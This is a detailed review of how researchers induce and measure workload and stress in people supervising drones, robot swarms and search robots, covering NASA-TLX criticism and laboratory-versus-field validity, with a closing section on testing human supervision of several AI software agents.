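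Few experiments on supervisors come close to this standard. The drone experiment with scripted criticism omitted one of the four combinations, six drones with criticism, and the criticism raised workload as well as distress. In one experiment in *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, high load worsened tracking and slowed reactions, but questionnaires on mood, stress and anxiety showed no reliable change. Demand can therefore rise without people reporting more stress, at least when little depends on how well they perform.

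### AeroStim and the problem of extra tasks

*Physiological activation regimes reveal distinct autonomic mechanisms underlying operational performance* (Di Pompeo, Tritto and colleagues, 2026) tried to induce workload and stress separately with AeroStim, the modular program based on MATB. The researchers recruited 50 university students and excluded eight because of corrupted or missing recordings. Of the remaining 42, 20 did only two primary tasks, tracking and system monitoring. The other 22 also did radio calls, fuel management and two Stroop-type tasks with conflicting information, which the researchers added to cause stress. The researchers assigned students to the groups at random.

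Each student did four exercises of up to six minutes. Di Pompeo and colleagues set the difficulty beforehand, using the ten levels of the Bedford workload scale as a guide. The first three exercises, at low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (8 to 9) difficulty, came in random order. The fourth, at level 10, always came last and was intended to make performance break down. After each exercise, students rated their workload on the Bedford scale and their stress from 0 to 10.

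| Difficulty | Workload, primary tasks only | Workload, with added tasks | Stress, primary tasks only | Stress, with added tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.90 | 2.69 | 2.50 | 2.02 |
| Medium | 4.54 | 5.49 | 3.11 | 4.62 |
| High | 8.72 | 8.65 | 5.70 | 5.75 |

Workload rose with difficulty in both groups, so AeroStim passes the dose-response check for workload. The "high" row probably combines the third level with the final exercise, because the paper elsewhere counts levels 7 to 10 as high. Putting the hardest exercise last sensibly kept its after-effects out of the other three, but fatigue could explain part of the rise.

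Di Pompeo and colleagues conclude that their results support AeroStim's construct validity, meaning that it changes workload and stress as intended. The evidence for stress as a separate state is weak because the stressor consisted of extra work, so the two groups differed in task demand as well as in any threat they felt. In a two-by-two design that varies workload and stress, the stressor should leave task demand unchanged, but here the conditions with and without the stressor would involve different amounts of work.

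The groups' stress ratings also differed noticeably only at medium difficulty, where the group with added tasks rated its stress 1.51 points higher. At easy difficulty, that group reported slightly less stress than the other, and at high difficulty the ratings were almost identical. Di Pompeo and colleagues describe the comparison as purely exploratory, without statistical significance, and report no test of it.

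Workload was also higher at medium difficulty, by 0.95 points. Stress ratings varied more between people, so the fairest comparison is in standard deviations. The difference was about 0.7 standard deviations for stress and 0.8 for workload, assuming one rating per person. The added tasks therefore seem to have raised workload at least as much as stress. A simple t-test on the published averages gives p-values of about 0.03 for stress and 0.01 for workload. Both are above the threshold of about 0.008 (0.05 ÷ 6) set by a strict correction for the six comparisons in the table.

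The group with only primary tasks also reported stress. Its average rating rose by 3.2 points from easy to high difficulty, more than twice the largest gap between the groups. AeroStim's energy bar, which drains over time and with every error or missed response, may have caused some of this increase. The paper describes the bar as a source of time pressure, and both groups had it.

The exercise ended early if the bar emptied. This happened in 28 of 80 exercises (35 per cent) in the group with only primary tasks, and these lasted 195 seconds on average instead of six minutes. In the group with added tasks, 29 of 90 exercises ended early, after an average of 233 seconds. (Twenty-two people doing four exercises each should give 88, and the paper does not explain the two extra.) Students who made the most mistakes therefore spent the least time under load, and many of their heart recordings were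 short. When Di Pompeo and colleagues recalculated the heart measures from only the first three minutes, those based on slow and fast rhythms in the heartbeat changed considerably.

The researchers mainly asked whether heart rate variability correlates with performance. They rescaled each student's variability from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), sorted the exercises into three ranges, and looked for correlations within each range. Rescaling makes the students comparable but removes any difference in how far their variability moved, so the rescaled values cannot show whether the added tasks affected the heart more strongly.

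Twelve measures of variability, five of performance, three ranges and two groups give 360 possible correlations. If none of them were real, about 18 would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The paper lists 30 as nominally significant. None remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the lowest corrected p-value was 0.12. The 30 are also not independent, because two of the measures are the same quantity with a different multiplier, so every correlation with one appears again with the other.

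One difference between the groups did remain significant after correction. Students with added tasks responded to gauge faults more slowly but gave fewer wrong responses. In the middle range of heart rate variability, for example, they took 2.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.05 seconds for students with only the primary tasks. Di Pompeo and colleagues link this to cautious decisions under stress. A simpler explanation is that people who are also watching fuel tanks and answering radio calls look at the gauges less often.

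The paper lists Next2u, the company that makes AeroStim, among its authors' affiliations. This is a good reason to want a replication by a team with no stake in the product, though it doesn't make the results wrong. That team could give both groups the same six tasks and add a stressor that requires no response, such as an observer, for only one group.

### Measures that respond to demand but do not agree

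If a rating, a heart signal and a brain signal all reflect workload, they should correlate, which is called convergent validity. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Psychometrics of Mental Workload* with 150 people, far more than most experiments that use as many sensors.

Participants worked with a simulated unmanned ground vehicle in four scenarios. They looked for threatening people in a video feed, changes in map symbols, or both at once. The researchers recorded EEG, heart activity, blood flow in the brain, blood oxygen at the front of the brain, and eye movements, and collected workload ratings.

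The measures responded to different demands. Participants rated spotting changes on the map as much more demanding than spotting threats, and while doing it they showed higher theta power in the EEG, more oxygen at the front of the brain and lower heart rate variability. Doing both tasks at once had little effect on these measures but shortened each gaze. An experimenter who used only heart rate variability might therefore conclude that a second task adds no load.

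A person's response on one measure also did little to predict their response on another. Someone whose heart responded strongly, for example, was not especially likely to have a strong brain response or to report a high workload. Correlations between NASA-TLX scores and the bodily measures were barely above the level expected by chance. An earlier report by the same team, *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial* (Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and colleagues, 2014), used factor analysis, which identifies groups of measures that rise and fall together. Each group came from a single bodily system, such as the heart or the eyes, and no general workload factor connected the groups.

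Two measures can both respond to demand without correlating with each other. These invented figures illustrate this with the change in each measure for four supervisors who go from two drones to six.

| Supervisor | Rise in workload rating | Rise in heart rate, beats per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 20 | 2 |
| Carla | 30 | 2 |
| Dev | 40 | 6 |
| Average | 25 | 4 |

Reported workload and heart rate both rise for every supervisor, so each would pass a check based on averages. But the correlation between them is zero. Dev's reported workload rises four times as much as Ana's, yet their heart rates rise by the same amount. A researcher comparing two displays could use either measure, but software deciding whether Dev needs help would reach a different decision depending on which one it used.

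Unreliable measurement could produce the same pattern, because random error weakens correlations. In standard test theory, the highest correlation two measures can normally show is:

Highest correlation = √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Two measures of exactly the same thing would correlate at about 0.8 if each had a reliability of 0.8. In the ground-vehicle experiment, each measure gave consistent results for the same person across conditions, so random error cannot explain correlations near zero between the measures. More likely, the body has several partly independent responses to demand, or people differ in how they respond, some mainly through the heart and others mainly through the brain.

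Ratings do not match performance closely either. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) lists ten comparisons between NASA-TLX scores and performance, from experiments with 101 to 342 people. People who reported more workload performed reliably worse in only four of the ten, with correlations from −0.21 to −0.35. Even in the strongest case, the ratings account for about 12 per cent of the differences in performance. People's ratings of their own performance, which are one part of the NASA-TLX, correlated reliably with their actual performance in seven of the ten. So people often knew when they were doing badly, but did not always report a high overall workload.

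Some of this disagreement may come from comparing different people, since two people can rate the same workload differently. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock note that ratings and signals may agree better within the same person over time. There are also cases where the two do agree. *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load* (Charles and Nixon, 2017) found that blink counts correlated with all six NASA-TLX scales during a tracking task, but only with mental demand when people monitored gauges and managed fuel. People blink less when a task is visually demanding, so blinking may be a good measure of visual load but a poor measure of load in general.

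Researchers should choose the measure for a manipulation check before they see the data. If they record ten independent signals and count the check as passed when any one of them changes significantly (p < 0.05), they have a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of passing it even when the manipulation has no effect.

### Criticism of the NASA-TLX

The NASA-TLX is the most common check on workload, but critics object to the way it combines six different ratings into one number. In *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) found that researchers analysing groups can mostly treat each of the six scales as interval, meaning that an increase from 20 to 40 is the same size as an increase from 40 to 60. For a single person, researchers can treat each scale only as ordinal, meaning that 60 is more than 40 by an unknown amount.

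Averaging ordinal ratings can give arbitrary results. Suppose a supervisor rates display A at 60 for mental demand and 20 for frustration, and display B at 40 and 30. The averages are 40 and 35, so A seems to involve more workload. But if only the order of her frustration ratings counts, the experimenter could replace the 30 with 50, because B would still have the higher frustration rating. B's average would then be 45, and B would seem to involve more workload even though her experience was the same.

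In group data, the steps within each NASA-TLX scale may be equal, but ten points of frustration may not represent as much workload as ten points of mental demand. Bolton and colleagues conclude that both the weighted and unweighted overall scores are mathematically meaningless, and recommend analysing the six scales separately.

*Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) reviews further problems with using the questionnaire in research on human-computer interaction. Some evidence suggests that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60. It is also unclear whether people rate a task's average, peak or total workload, which matters for a mission with nine quiet minutes and one frantic minute. In two studies the paper cites, people who only waited still gave average scores of 12.0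 and 14.8. In their own experiment, Babaei and colleagues found little evidence that the NASA-TLX or a newer questionnaire based on multiple resource theory was sensitive or agreed with other measures.

Differences between versions of the NASA Task Load Index make it harder to compare scores across laboratories. Babaei and colleagues found two versions on NASA's website, one with scales that run from "low" to "high" and another from "very low" to "very high". Taylor's doctoral thesis, *Tipping the Scales*, also criticises inconsistent rounding. According to a database of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, the index meets only 38 per cent of the database's guidelines for developing a scale.

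After surveying 550 studies, Hart, who developed the questionnaire with Staveland, called it reasonably easy to use and reliably sensitive to the changes that matter in experiments. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* defends the questionnaire on other grounds, arguing that concepts such as workload need not correspond to anything real as long as measuring them helps to predict outcomes. By this standard, a score that mixes unlike things is acceptable if it predicts who will make mistakes. The ten comparisons with performance suggest that the questionnaire's scores often don't, although they may predict other things, such as whether someone can take on another task.

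The total workload score is sensitive enough to confirm that six drones feel more demanding than two, but it can't separate workload from stress, because on one of its six scales, frustration, people rate how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed" they felt. If an observer raises a supervisor's frustration from 20 to 80 without changing her other ratings, her unweighted score rises by 60 ÷ 6 = 10 points, which is more than the seven-point gap between reliable and unreliable software in the two-hour drone experiment. If she gives frustration the highest weight, her weighted score rises by 60 × 5 ÷ 15 = 20 points. A researcher who looks only at the total would conclude that being watched had increased her workload.

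The developers included frustration deliberately. Three of the scales describe the demands of the task, and the other three (effort, performance and frustration) describe how the person interacts with it. Including frustration fits their definition of workload as the burden a person bears, but it is a problem for anyone who defines workload as the mental capacity in use.

Helton, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *The National Aviation and Space Agency Task Load Index (NASA-TLX)*, replaced the frustration and performance scales with scales for emotional demand and the demand of monitoring one's own performance. The new version better fitted a single workload score. They suggest dropping physical demand too, since it may not combine sensibly with mental demands. But criticism could still raise emotional demand, so this version may not separate workload from stress any better than the original.

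In *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, Mansikka and Virtanen (2026) found that frustration grouped with mental demand and time pressure, and that these three scales together nearly reproduced the overall score. This is a reason to keep the frustration scale. However, some of the agreement is automatic, because the three scales make up half of the overall score, and the grouping may show only that overloaded pilots get frustrated. To find out whether frustration measures workload or stress, researchers would have to add a stressor, such as an observer, without changing the mission, and see whether frustration rises while mental demand and time pressure stay the same.

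## Checking realism against real missions

Researchers can induce the workload or stress they intended in an experiment and still learn little about supervisors on real missions. Ecological validity is the degree to which experimental results hold in the real setting. To judge it, researchers need to know whether a simulation looks real, requires the same decisions as the real job, and puts people in the same mental state. These are often called physical, functional and psychological fidelity, and a simulation can have one without the others.

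### Looks, decisions and mental states

The virtual nuclear power plant in *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* looks realistic because its developers built it from video and three-dimensional scans of a plant in Austria. One person flies a drone that detects radiation, while another drives a ground robot with an arm. Some of the operators' decisions are realistic too. For example, the drone has a short radio range, so its pilot has to keep it near the ground robot.

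Other parts of the job are much easier than in reality. Once the arm is close enough, the operator turns a valve or picks up a rescue dummy with one click. On a real mission, getting a gripper around the valve could be the hardest part. No real person is at risk from radiation or waiting to be rescued either, so even perfect graphics may not produce the fear or caution of a real emergency.

A simulation can also require realistic decisions without realistic graphics. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues, 2025) describes a training simulator for air traffic controllers with a rendered view from the tower. People called pseudo-pilots steer the simulated aircraft and talk to the controller only by radio. If a plain map replaced the view, the controller would lose some visual information but would still have to plan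 around pilots who answer late or mishear. Similarly, the Trier test looks nothing like a control room but can produce the stress of failing in front of other people.

Each kind of fidelity needs its own check. Participants can say whether a simulation looks real. Researchers can check the decisions by listing those that supervisors make on a real mission, with the information and time available for each, and seeing which ones the simulation requires. To check the mental state, researchers need to take the same measurements in the simulation and on real missions.

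### Simulated worlds as a compromise

The psychologists Berndt Brehmer and Dietrich Dörner argued for using simulated environments, called microworlds, in *Experiments with Computer-Simulated Microworlds* (1993). They considered traditional laboratory tasks too simple for the results to apply to real work, and real work too complex for researchers to establish cause and effect. A microworld is complex, changes over time, and hides some of what the person needs to know. The Firefighter Robot Game is a small example.

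An experimenter can start every participant in the same situation, record each action, and repeat a disaster without hurting anyone. But as in any mission game, participants' choices make their results harder to compare.

Another objection is that designers can include only the difficulties they know about and consider important, so a microworld may leave out whatever makes the real job hard. Two tasks, such as a firefighting game and a drone patrol, can also both be complex, changeable and partly hidden but require different decisions. Researchers still have to compare a microworld with the job it is meant to represent.

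### The same values or the same order

A simulation has absolute validity for a measure if it produces the same values as the field, and relative validity if it puts the conditions in the same order. The heart rates below are invented averages, in beats per minute, for the same group of supervisors in a real mission and two simulators.

| Condition | Real mission | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
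| Two drones | 90 | 72 | 91 |
| Six drones | 98 | 77 | 99 |
| Six drones, one failing | 110 | 85 | 97 |
| Average | 99 | 78 | 96 |

Simulator A has relative but not absolute validity. Its heart rate values are far too low, but they correctly rise with six drones and rise further with a failure. Simulator B has a more realistic average, but the failure wrongly appears slightly less demanding than normal flying with six drones.

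How much validity researchers need depends on how they will use the results. To find out which of two displays causes less strain, they need a simulator that ranks the displays correctly. To set an alarm that sounds above a certain heart rate, they need a simulator that produces realistic heart rates. On these averages, an alarm set at 95 beats per minute would never sound in Simulator A, but on the real mission it would sound whenever the supervisor had six drones.

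A simulator can also reproduce the correct order of conditions without reproducing the size of an effect. In the real mission, heart rate rises by 20 beats per minute from the easiest condition to the hardest, compared with 13 in Simulator A. Subtracting resting heart rate would not correct this difference.

### One person and about 100 robots

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They studied a field exercise that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran in November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an Army base. Small drones and ground robots searched a mock town for printed markers that represented clues, enemies and explosives. Some markers could disable a robot until a simulated medic revived it.

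One person, the swarm commander, directed the robots through a virtual-reality headset. The commander could launch a prepared plan or order a task, such as inspecting a building. For an ordered task, the software chose the robots, which then planned their own routes. Other people changed batteries, watched for danger and managed the communications software. The result therefore applies to one commander with highly automated robots and a support team.

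Two commanders took turns. About every ten minutes, they rated their workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7. Software also estimated their workload every five seconds from heart, breathing, movement, voice and noise data. Its developers had trained it on a version of MATB-II with the tasks spread over several monitors. Estimates of 60 or more counted as overload, and estimates of 25 or less counted as underload.

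Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in the overload range, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. The average estimate was 46.6, and no estimates were in the underload range. Adams and colleagues report an overload share of 3.2 per cent, apparently because they divided by the number of normal-load estimates instead of the total.

These figures are less precise than they look. The commanders could not wear an eye tracker under the headset, so the researchers used an average from a model of the laboratory task as the visual workload score. A commander straining to follow 100 robots therefore got the same visual score as one with little to watch. This could hide overload, and also underload, because the fixed score raised even the lowest estimates.

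The noise meter failed during every shift. In the five shifts with some valid readings, 78 per cent of the readings were unusable. The researchers replaced unusable readings with random values based on the valid ones. Variation in noise was one of three inputs to the cognitive workload estimate, so part of that estimate was random.

Stress may have biased the estimates in the other direction. At the start of one shift, the software estimated the commander's physical workload at 61, although the commander was moving too little to explain it. Adams and colleagues attribute this to the effect of stress on heart rate and breathing. The exercise is good evidence that one person could direct missions of this size, but much weaker evidence about how often that person was overloaded.

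### The same commanders with virtual and real robots

Rain moved one day's shifts to a hotel conference room, where the two commanders used the same headset and interface with only virtual robots. This allows a rough comparison with their shifts in the field, most of which combined real and virtual robots. The averages below are calculated from the published results for each shift. The original stress and fatigue ratings were converted to a scale from 1 to 100.

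| Commander and measure | Hotel, virtual robots only | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Commander 1: estimated workload | 48.3 | 43.0 |
| Commander 1: stress | 32 | 35 |
| Commander 1: fatigue | 34 | 40 |
| Commander 2: estimated workload | 47.7 | 49.6 |
| Commander 2: stress | 15 | 34 |
| Commander 2: fatigue | 24 | 45 |

Estimated workload was about five points higher in the hotel for one commander and two points lower for the other. Both reported more stress and fatigue in the field, although the difference in stress was small for Commander 1. (The paper gives average field stress as 40.41 and 44.67, but these figures match the fatigue ratings.)

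The comparison is too weak to establish absolute validity. Commander 2 had only one measured shift in the hotel, and the missions differed. The hotel shifts also came first and were shorter, so the higher fatigue in the field may reflect the days of work in between. No voice data were available from the hotel, so the researchers used an average from the model for speech workload there too.

Testing relative validity would require the same conditions in simulated and real missions. Because the interface treats real and virtual robots alike, each commander could run the same plan with 30 and with 100 robots in both settings, in varied order. Researchers could then see whether the larger group raises workload in both.

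### What strained the commanders

Distinguished visitors watched about the first 35 minutes of one shift. Fifteen minutes before the shift began, the commander rated stress at 7 out of 7. While the visitors watched, 16.2 per cent of the workload estimates were in the overload range. After they left, this fell to 4.7 per cent, and the commander's stress ratings also fell.

Being watched probably contributed to the change, as the laboratory work on social judgement would predict. However, the team also wanted to impress the visitors by launching all 91 available robots at once and keeping as many as possible moving. The commander had an audience and more work at the same time, so the change cannot be attributed to either alone.

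The load depended on more than the number of robots. The longest continuous period of estimated overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on a day of strong winds and network failures. The commander had only 30 virtual robots at the time but was trying to send orders through a faulty system. Half an hour later, the same commander had more than 100 virtual robots at work, and most load estimates stayed in the normal range.

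Later in that shift, real drones began falling out of the sky. Teammates wanted the commander to bring the others back, but the display was not receiving the data needed to do so. Estimated workload rose, and Adams and colleagues describe the episode as stressful. The episode fell between two of the ten-minute checks, so there was no stress rating during it. Another rating, due when estimated workload was high, was missed because of a distraction. Ratings may therefore be missing for the moments of high stress or workload that matter most.

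### Sixteen search-and-rescue missions

The DARPA Subterranean Challenge was a competition in which robots searched tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces for objects such as ropes, helmets and mannequins representing survivors. Each team could have one human supervisor. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) studied 16 missions based on the challenge. They analysed records of four one-hour cave missions, then ran 12 half-hour missions at an outdoor test site in Brisbane. The workload ratings and most of the interviews come from the 12 new missions.

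Two operators took part, each with experience of about 100 earlier missions. In six missions, the operator could redirect the robots or drive them by joystick. In the other six, the robots explored on their own, and the operator only checked the objects they reported. Most missions used three robots.

With an operator in charge, the teams found 90 of 96 objects, compared with 81 when the robots explored alone. Operators gave higher NASA-TLX ratings for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort when they were in charge. They also took longer to look at a robot's report, averaging 1 minute 43 seconds instead of 1 minute 8 seconds. The longer times agree with the ratings, since directing robots left less time for checking reports. However, the operators had no instruction to check reports as fast as possible.

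The order of the missions weakens the comparison. Each operator first directed the robots, then watched them explore the same course on their own. By the second mission, the operator already knew the layout and where many of the objects were, which may have made checking the reports easier. Half of the mission pairs should have had the opposite order. The 12 missions also involved only two operators, too few to show how people in general would respond.

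### What raised and lowered the operators' load

The operators said driving a robot by joystick took up nearly all their attention. One said, "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else". If one robot needed driving through a door and another up a hill, he would have to choose between them. More robots, difficult courses and shorter missions also made the work harder or more stressful.

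Technical trouble added to the strain, sometimes before the mission began. One operator said that stress from preparing the robots carried over into the mission and made him perform worse. It was also stressful when the scoring system kept rejecting an operator's reports of an object for no clear reason. As far as he could tell, he had located the object well. The reports may have been rejected because someone had entered its position wrongly.

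The same operator said that watching the robots without being allowed to help was less stressful but more frustrating. A supervisor who can only watch might therefore rate frustration high on the NASA-TLX without feeling much pressure.

A safety observer followed each robot and could stop it in an emergency. The operator said he could "offload that worry to them", and that he might have been more stressed if he had watched the robots alone. This is one person's account, not a comparison of missions with and without observers, but it suggests that safety staff in any field test may remove some of the responsibility that makes a real mission stressful.

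*Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a similar experience for another team in the same competition, which used larger groups of robots. The team first planned for very little human involvement, but at its first event the supervisor noticed that robots were reporting some objects wrongly, so the team added ways to intervene. The supervisor's workload rose considerably as the robots became more numerous and complex, until improvements to the display reduced it.

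### Field strain and laboratory strain

Most sources of strain in the two field studies have some laboratory equivalent.

| Source of strain | Example from the field | Closest laboratory method |
|---|---|---|
| Competing tasks | Two robots need driving by hand at once | More drones or MATB tasks |
| Deadlines | An unexplored area remains near the end of a mission | Expiring targets or a countdown |
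| Technical faults | The network fails or the display stops updating | Scripted failures or unreliable automation |
| Being watched | Visitors observe the mission | An evaluator or criticism |
| Talking to others | The team leader asks for information and gives instructions | MATB radio calls |
| Danger to others | A wrong order could launch a drone near staff | Electric shocks or lost money |
| Earlier strain | Robots break down before the mission | No close equivalent |

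Even the closest laboratory method can be quite different from a real mission. When an MATB pump fails, it turns red and the participant knows what to do. When a real drone does not take off, the cause may be the drone, the network, the software or the order it was given, and several people may have to investigate while the supervisor waits. An experimenter could simulate this by hiding the cause of a fault and giving different clues to different team members. Some faults should have no solution within the time available, because supervisors sometimes have to abandon a robot.

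Real faults can also leave the supervisor unable to act. When drones were falling from the sky, the commander had too many orders to give and could not get them through. An experiment that only adds events to raise workload would not reproduce this loss of control, which Dickerson and Kemeny linked to larger cortisol responses in laboratory tasks.

### Students and professionals

Students are easy to recruit, but professionals may find the same task less demanding and use different strategies. Suppose a display shows the battery, speed and planned route of every drone. Students may find it overwhelming, while experienced supervisors use it to spot trouble early. Researchers who tested only students would then choose the wrong display, even if the simulated missions were perfectly realistic.

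The operators in the Brisbane missions show how much experience can affect supervision. Each had about 100 missions of experience, and they said few events surprised them. They still came to trust the robots more after watching them explore alone, and said they would intervene less in future. Someone new to the system might intervene far more often and have a higher workload with the same robots.

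People who take part in field studies may not be typical professionals. Both swarm commanders had helped develop the system they used and had been on the project for about four years. They could fix some software problems during a mission, which an ordinary supervisor probably could not. They also had a reason to want the exercise to succeed. A better test would include trained supervisors who had not helped build the robots.

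### Long shifts and quiet periods

Most laboratory conditions last minutes, whereas the field shifts at Fort Campbell lasted one to three and a half hours. The team spent an average of 13.5 hours a day at the site, seven days a week. In each of two shifts of about two hours, the commander's fatigue rating rose from 2 to 5 out of 7. A ten-minute overload condition cannot test how a supervisor would handle the same event at the end of such a shift.

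The exercises were also busier than many real watches. The robots in the Brisbane missions found their first object within about three minutes on average. A real supervisor might watch a border or a pipeline for hours before anything happens, which leads to underload and passive fatigue. Grzeszczuk and colleagues report a similar pattern in air traffic control, based on one author's experience as a controller. Orderly periods alternate with sudden peaks, and controllers need to keep some capacity free for an emergency even during a peak.

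To test whether long quiet periods slow supervisors' responses, an experimenter could have one group handle a drone failure after five quiet minutes and another handle the same failure after two quiet hours. Both groups should get the same training and warning signs. If the second group responds more slowly, a short test will overestimate how well supervisors handle emergencies at work.

### Teammates and real consequences

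Teammates can reduce or add to a supervisor's load. In the nuclear plant simulation, 16 people worked in pairs. With a shared display, their average NASA-TLX score was 38.2 when they sat together and 57.7 when they worked in separate places. They also finished faster together, in 293 seconds compared with 352. People who work apart have to explain more in words because they can't point or see what the other person is doing. An experiment with one supervisor includes neither the help from a teammate nor the extra work of communicating.

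The largest group of robots at Fort Campbell also had two commanders at once, who divided the town between them. Workload was measured for only one of them, and none of the estimates reached the overload range. But the network failed repeatedly, and this commander spent some of the shift waiting, so the low estimates may be due as much to the waiting as to the shared work.

Real consequences are the hardest part of a mission to reproduce. One commander described feeling "red lined" when he had to pick out virtual drones from a launch area that also contained real ones. Choosing a real drone by mistake could have endangered the staff nearby. In a simulation, the task would require the same clicks and nearly the same search, but a mistake would hurt nobody.

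Researchers cannot ethically put people in danger to create this feeling, but they can measure supervisors during work that already carries some risk, provided the measurements do not distract them. They can also have the same people make the same decisions in a simulator and compare the results. Noise, weather and teammates would contribute to any difference along with danger, so the simulation should reproduce those three conditions as closely as possible.

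### Moving towards real work in phases

Grzeszczuk and colleagues propose four phases for developing systems that monitor people in safety-critical jobs, but they do not report testing the whole sequence.

| Phase | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple game | Air traffic control game | Cheap, with many willing volunteers | May fit the real job poorly |
| Core parts of the job | Custom program or basic flight trainer | Reproduces the important tasks | Participants need training |
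| Full simulation | Complete cockpit on a moving platform | Immersive | Expensive |
| Real work | Test during normal duties | Checks the system where people will use it | May disrupt work or need official approval |

The early phases help researchers find faults cheaply and drop sensors that add nothing. The professionals who take part later should then have a smaller, more comfortable set of equipment to wear. Grzeszczuk and colleagues also favour automatic measurements, partly because even researchers living in a simulated lunar base had trouble completing short reports regularly.

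The proposal does not address a risk of dropping sensors early. A signal that barely changes in a game may change considerably when lives are at stake, and researchers who drop its sensor after the first phase will never find out. They could keep a wider set of sensors for a small group in every phase and make the final choice only after taking some measurements during real work.

Several things also change between phases. If volunteers play the game and professionals use the full simulator, a difference in heart rate could come from the people or the setting. Some professionals should therefore complete all the phases, and at least one task should stay the same throughout. For example, they could reroute aircraft around a storm in the game, the simulator and real work.

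Performance scores also need to match the job. Grzeszczuk and colleagues point out that an air traffic controller must do more than avoid collisions. Letting two aircraft come closer than the rules allow is an incident, and a controller should not give an instruction that would cause a collision if the radio failed. If a game scored only crashes, a controller who made these errors without causing a crash would get the same score as a careful one.

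Professionals may also worry that their employer will use the measurements to judge or dismiss them. Someone who fears this might hide fatigue or become more stressed because of the monitoring itself. Researchers can reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand who will see the data and preventing managers from seeing individual results.

### Supervising AI software agents

Supervising several AI software agents, such as programs that write code, search documents or answer customers, resembles supervising robots in some ways. In both cases, the person sets goals, checks reports and intervenes when something goes wrong. However, neither Adams and colleagues nor Robinson and colleagues tested software agents, so their results cannot show how many such agents one person can supervise.

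The differences between supervising coding agents and supervising robots could matter a great deal. A coding agent can often wait for an answer without harm, but a drone uses up its battery while it waits. Coding mistakes may be harder to notice, because they can look like finished work, whereas a robot stuck in a doorway stops moving on the map. Checking several coding agents' work may also involve mostly reading, so multiple resource theory would predict strong interference between the tasks.

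Researchers could test whether the robot findings apply to agents by asking people to supervise two, four or six agents, with the same number of planted mistakes per agent. They would record workload ratings, time spent checking and the share of mistakes each person catches. Repeating the comparison with experienced staff on their normal work would show whether the conditions rank in the same order outside the laboratory.
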